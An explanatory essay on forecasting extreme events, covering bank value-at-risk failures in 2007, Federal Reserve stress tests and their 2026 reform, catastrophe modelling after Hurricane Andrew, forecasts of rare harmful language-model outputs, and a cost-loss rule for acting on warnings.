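Comparing ordinary events isn't enough to show that two systems are similar. Two rivers may respond in the same way to moderate rain but differently once one of them overflows its banks and spreads across a plain. A better test is to hide the extreme events of one system and try to predict them from the records of the others, as Sun and colleagues did with the Western Pacific and the North Atlantic. This test works only for systems that have already had extreme events. For a river that has never had one, the forecaster has to assume that it resembles the rivers that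 passed the test.

A storm stronger than any observed on Earth has no precedent in any region. Sun and colleagues suggest simulating such storms with physics-based models and adding the simulations to the AI model's training data. The forecaster then has to assume that the physics-based model is right about storms nobody has observed, rather than that two regions are alike.

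## What follows for forecasting risk

Banks and insurers have to prepare for losses larger than any they have suffered. They can measure the risk from past losses if those are enough to predict extreme ones. Otherwise, they have to start from outside conditions that might arise and calculate what those would cost. Both industries once relied mainly on past losses, and both gave outside conditions a larger role after losing a great deal of money.

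### Value at risk

A bank's value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that its trading positions should exceed only rarely, for example on 1% of days. The most common way to calculate it is historical simulation. The bank works out what its current positions would have gained or lost on each day of the past few years, then sorts the results. With 750 days of data, the 1% VaR lies between the seventh and eighth worst results. The method treats tomorrow as a random draw from those 750 days, so it assumes stationarity.

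*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) compared the daily VaRs of five large US banks with their trading results. Before June 2007 the VaRs were too cautious, and losses almost never exceeded them. During the crisis that followed, losses exceeded the 1% VaR on 2.7 to 4% of days at three of the banks, and on 5% and 10% of days at the other two. The trading results included fees, which offset some of the losses, so the positions themselves probably did worse.

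The VaRs did rise, but over months. The banks used between one and five years of market data, and the data were about a month out of date on average. In the example of calm and stressed days, the 1% VaR is about 2.3 after 750 calm days. If 20 stressed days follow, it rises only to about 2.8, because the other 730 days in the window are still calm. The true 1% loss on a stressed day is 11.6, and losses exceed 2.8 on 29% of such days.

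O'Brien and Szerszen also calculated VaRs from each bank's past trading results alone, using GARCH, the volatility model that reacts to each day's move. Losses in the crisis still exceeded these VaRs too often, but less often than they exceeded the banks' own, and the days when they did no longer came in clusters. The banks' VaRs therefore failed partly because the banks were too slow to use their own data, so the failure is weaker evidence that forecasts need information from the environment than it first appears. But GARCH overreacted to single large losses, and it too adjusts only after the first one.

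In *Risk Management Lessons*, Jorion defends risk managers by quoting Stulz's remark that a large loss can happen even when risk management is flawless. That is true of a single loss, but it is a poor defense when losses exceed a limit on one day in ten that they should exceed on only 1% of days. *Exceptions to the rule* reports that regulators had treated days when losses exceeded the VaR as an early warning of weak risk models, but that in the crisis such days did not predict which banks would get into trouble.

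VaR also doesn't measure how far a loss might exceed the limit, whereas expected shortfall does, because it is the average of all losses beyond the VaR. Under a bell curve, the expected shortfall for the worst 2.5% of days is almost the same as the 1% VaR. If losses follow a power law with an exponent of 2, it is 26% larger. In March 2026 US regulators proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall in their market risk rules, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). AnalystPrep's *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB)* explains that under the international version of this reform, banks calculate expected shortfall from a 250-day period of severe stress.

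Using a stressed period deals with the slow response, since a bank then holds enough capital for stress even on calm days. But the period still comes from the past, so it can't include conditions worse than any in the data. Expected shortfall is also harder to estimate than VaR when the tail is heavy. In O'Brien and Szerszen's tests, their estimates of it were too low during the crisis, when a bank needs them most.

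### Stress tests

A stress test starts from the environment. In the formula p(x) = Σ p(x | z) p(z), the regulator picks one severe condition z and estimates the losses under it. The calculation leaves out p(z), the probability of that condition. FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* notes that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, emphasizes that its scenarios are not forecasts.

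In the 2026 scenario, a severe global recession, unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39% (RegReport, *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests*, 2026). The Federal Reserve put these numbers and data from 32 banks into its own models, which projected each bank's revenues and losses. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the banks would lose more than $708 billion in total, but their combined capital ratio would fall by only 1.6 percentage points. The capital ratio is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, divided by the banks' assets, weighted by risk.

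That was the smallest fall since a 2020 reform of the tests, as Kyle Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*. The banks haven't necessarily become safer. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, had described the proposed scenario as milder than earlier ones, and a milder scenario produces smaller losses at the same banks. The group of banks tested also changes from year to year.

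In September 2026 the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to change its bank stress tests. It will ask for public comments every year on the scenarios and major changes to its models. Starting in 2028, it will set each bank's capital buffer from the average of the bank's last two results. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level, according to 鲍's report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Banking groups welcomed the vote and said openness makes the tests more accurate and helps banks plan.

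Barr cast the only vote against the plan, having already given ten objections to it in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). The most serious is that banks will game the test. Once they know the models, they can buy assets whose risks the models underestimate, or make their balance sheets look safer for the test. If many banks do this, they will end up holding the same assets, which creates a new risk for the whole system. Barr also expects banks to neglect their own risk models in favor of the Federal Reserve's, creating a "model monoculture" in which everyone misses the same dangers.

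Weather forecasters don't have this difficulty. A hurricane is no more likely to hit the houses that an insurer's model undervalues, but a bank can choose its risks after reading the model. The case for openness also has some merit, since outsiders can correct errors that nobody would find in a secret model. Barr replies that banks will report only the errors that raise their capital requirements. He calculates that the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have made projected capital about $115 billion higher in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Federal Reserve said that a change to its revenue model would largely offset this, but Barr doubts that the offset will last.

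The two-year average makes the buffer requirement steadier by making it respond more slowly. If a bank's result calls for a buffer of 3% one year and 6% the next, the bank will have to hold only 4.5% in the year when the danger appears. Slow response was also the weakness of the banks' VaRs in 2007.

Barr points out that the tests also leave out contagion within the banking system, in which trouble at one large bank causes losses at others. A test can therefore start from the right recession and still underestimate the losses, because the outside shock is only the first stage of many crises. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, wants regulators to stop using the tests to set capital requirements and instead use them as a flexible way to look for weaknesses. That would make the tests harder to game, but banks would have less idea of how much capital they need.

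### Insurance after Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew hit southern Florida in August 1992, 17 years after a major hurricane had last struck the state. Many insurers had judged the danger from recent losses, the largest of which was about $4 billion, from Hurricane Hugo in South Carolina in 1989. Insurance & Technology reports that people in the industry had come to regard $7 billion as the most a hurricane could cost them. Andrew cost $15.5 billion, and eleven insurers became insolvent. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Lawmakers must be careful* (2007), the insolvencies left nearly 25,000 claims unpaid, worth $500 million in total.

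Seventeen years without a major hurricane are weak evidence of safety. If a major hurricane has a 5% chance of striking an area each year, there is a 42% chance that none will strike in 17 years. An insurer that set its prices from those years alone would have charged nothing for the risk. The insurers who looked to Hugo did use evidence from another place, but they treated the Charleston area, near where Hugo came ashore, as similar to the Miami area. Charleston is much smaller than Miami, and the value of the property at risk was very different.

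Karen Clark had built a catastrophe model more than five years before Andrew, but few insurers used it. Such a model has separate parts for hazard, exposure and damage. The hazard part contains thousands of simulated storms, each with a path, a strength and a yearly probability. The exposure part lists the insured buildings. The damage part gives the share d of a building's value that a wind of speed w destroys. The loss from one storm is then

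loss = Σ V × d(w)

where the sum runs over all the buildings and V is the value of each. To find the yearly chance of a loss above some level, the insurer adds up the probabilities of all the storms that would cause one, which is accurate as long as the total is small.

With this method, an insurer can account for changes that aren't in its past claims. If a storm would destroy 5% of the insured property in a county with 200,000 houses worth $100,000 each, the loss is $1 billion. If builders double the number of houses, the loss becomes $2 billion, even if no storm has struck since. Insurers needed much better data to do this. Business Insurance's *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022) recounts that before Andrew, reinsurers (the companies that insure insurers) usually knew only the total insured value in each state.

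Within hours of Andrew's landfall, Clark's company estimated the insured losses at up to $13 billion. Clients reacted with "skepticism to outrage", according to Business Insurance (2012). The upper figure was 16% too low, but much closer than the supposed maximum of $7 billion. Because the storm's location was already known, the estimate tested the exposure and damage parts of the model, but not its probabilities.

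Those probabilities are harder to check. If an area has had five major hurricanes in a century, the typical error in their estimated frequency is about 45%, and simulating thousands of extra storms doesn't reduce it. Errors in the damage estimates don't average out either. If real roofs are weaker than the model assumes, it will underestimate the losses from every storm.

Clark later became a critic of how insurers use these models. PropertyCasualty360's *Are insurers prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016) argues that the models' "probable maximum losses" often give a false sense of security. The article promotes a newer, competing method from Clark's second company and gives no general measure of the models' errors, but its criticism is plausible. A probable maximum loss is a point on a curve, like VaR, and a storm can cost more. An insurer with an acceptable figure for its whole business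 may still have far too many policies in one city. The newer method starts from a storm of a given rarity and calculates its cost, which resembles a bank's stress test.

Insurers sell policies for a year at a time, so they need to know the chance of a loss over the coming year. They don't need the date of the next hurricane, which no catastrophe model gives. Estimating that chance is the frequency task, which extreme value theory also addresses. Outside information improves the estimate because it lets insurers calculate the losses from storms that have never happened.

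### Rare failures of language models

Developers of AI systems also have to estimate risks from a record that may be too short. They may test a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, on a few thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict failures too rare to appear in the test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

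A query that gets a safe answer in the test may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. Jones and colleagues measured this chance, p, for each query, either by sampling many answers or from the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words. They then looked at the worst query in a set of n. As n grows, they found, p tends to rise according to

−log p = A n^(−k)

where A and k are constants that they estimated from the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it falls by a third with every further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 queries has a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

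Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query in a set of 90,000. For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They tested the method on sets up to 1,000 times larger than the original, far short of billions of queries.

The forecasts assume that queries in the test and after release come from the same distribution. If the system is the language model, the queries are its environment, so the forecasts assume that the environment is stationary. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when this assumption is false, but they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may find new uses for it. Either could sharply raise the model's failure rate without any change to the model itself. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the measurements on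 real queries after release, which would make the forecasts less vulnerable to such changes.

### Forecasting the environment itself

Information from the environment has a limit that applies in every field. A forecaster who knows today's conditions has to predict how long they will last, and this becomes harder as the lead time grows. Suppose today is a stressed day, in the version of the example where spells of stress last 20 days on average. The chance that a day k days from now will also be stressed is

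0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9495^k

The first term is the long-run share of stressed days. The second is the extra risk due to today's stress, and it halves about every 13 days. Multiplying the result by 4.55%, the chance of a move beyond 10 on a stressed day, gives the following forecasts.

| Days ahead | Chance of stress | Chance of a move beyond 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 36% | 1.6% |
| 60 | 5.4% | 0.25% |
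| 120 | 1.2% | 0.054% |
| Long-run average | 1% | 0.0455% |

Sixty days ahead, the risk is still more than five times the average. After 120 days the forecaster knows little more than the long-run frequency, even though today's measurement was perfect and the link between stress and large moves is exact.

Even with better data on today's conditions, a forecaster still needs something that predicts future conditions, and the same question then arises for each such predictor. Someone who expects crashes to follow credit booms has to predict how long a boom will continue. Flood forecasters can use measured rainfall for a warning a few hours ahead, but for a warning two days ahead they have to forecast the rain, so the accuracy of the weather forecast limits the accuracy of the flood forecast.

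How quickly the extra information fades therefore matters as much as its amount. The forecast for tomorrow is excellent for a trader who can reduce a position within minutes. A bank that needs three months to raise new capital can hardly use that forecast, so it has to hold the capital beforehand.

### When a warning is worth acting on

A warning can be useful even if it is usually wrong. Suppose a precaution costs C and would avoid a loss of L if the event happens. With a probability p of the event, the precaution saves p × L on average, so it is worth taking when

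p > C / L

If a precaution costs 1 and would avoid a loss of 100, it is worth taking when the chance of that loss is above 1%. The long-run chance of a move beyond 10 is 0.0455%, so a forecaster who knows only this figure will never recommend the precaution. On a stressed day, the forecast for the next day is 4.3%, so the precaution is worthwhile. The forecast stays above 1% for up to 29 days ahead. At 60 days ahead it is 0.25%, so it is better to wait.

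Over 10,000 days, someone who never takes the precaution loses about 455, from four or five large moves. Someone who takes it the day after every stressed day pays 100 for precautions and loses about 23 on the first days of new stressed spells, for a total of 123. This policy reduces the total cost by 73%, even with about 22 false alarms for every hit. Outside data that revealed each day's conditions the evening before would reduce the total only to 100. If those data cost more than 23 to collect, using the record alone is better.

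Under this rule, a forecast can change a decision only if C / L is between about 0.0023%, the chance of a move beyond 10 after a calm day, and 4.3%. Below this range, the precaution is worth taking every day, and above it, the precaution is never worth taking. The rule also applies to rogue waves. When the alarm that Breunung and Balachandran developed sounds, the probability of such a wave rises to about 0.4%, so a captain should respond if the response costs less than 1/250 of the loss it would avoid. Slowing down might meet this test, while abandoning the voyage probably wouldn't.

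The calculation needs a figure for L, which Taleb would say nobody has when losses have a heavy tail. A wrong figure can reverse the decision. If the avoided loss is 1,000 instead of 100, the ratio falls to 0.1%, and the 60-day forecast justifies the precaution too. The rule also assumes that only the average matters. If a single loss would bankrupt a company, the company has reason to act at lower probabilities, because it would not survive to benefit from the average.

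Precautions can also affect the event. If every bank sells risky assets when its VaR rises, the sales may push prices down further. O'Brien and Szerszen found that banks' VaRs did rise together in the crisis, but they doubt the effect was strong because the VaRs rose so slowly. A measure that responded faster would give better warnings but could also make the fall in prices worse.

### A procedure for forecasters

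Nobody can tell in advance whether a particular system's record will be enough, but a forecaster can find out in a reasonable order.

1. Fix the event, the threshold, the lead time and the boundary of the system before looking at any results. The lead time should be how long the precaution takes.

2. Build one forecast from the system's record, X, and another from the record together with the outside data, Z. Compare them on events that neither has used. For each occasion, take the probability that each forecast gave to what actually happened, and average log₂(probability with Z / probability without Z). If both forecasts are accurate, this average estimates I(E; Z | X), the information that the outside data add. Whole episodes should be held out together, because days in the same spell of stress are too alike to serve as separate tests. The outside data must also be the figures available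 at the time, without later corrections. If the system has had too few extreme events, the forecaster can pool records from similar systems or repeat the test at several lower thresholds to see whether the benefit grows.

3. Measure how fast the outside conditions change and compare this with the lead time. If their influence halves every 13 days, as in the example, they are a good basis for precautions that take a day and a poor one for precautions that take three months. For the slower precautions, the forecaster needs either a predictor of the conditions or a long-run frequency.

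4. Use C / L to decide which warnings to act on, and limit the losses from events that come without one.

Florida's insurers took much of the last step after Hurricane Andrew. Claims Journal (2012) lists stricter checks on coastal property, stronger building codes and hurricane deductibles, which make homeowners pay the first part of the damage. Insurers also began to sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn a high return but lose money if a disaster is large enough. In 1993 the state set up a fund that reimburses insurers for part of their hurricane losses. According to Insurance Journal's *25 Years Later* (2017), the fund had $17.6 billion available that year, slightly more than Andrew cost insurers in 1992, before adjusting for inflation.
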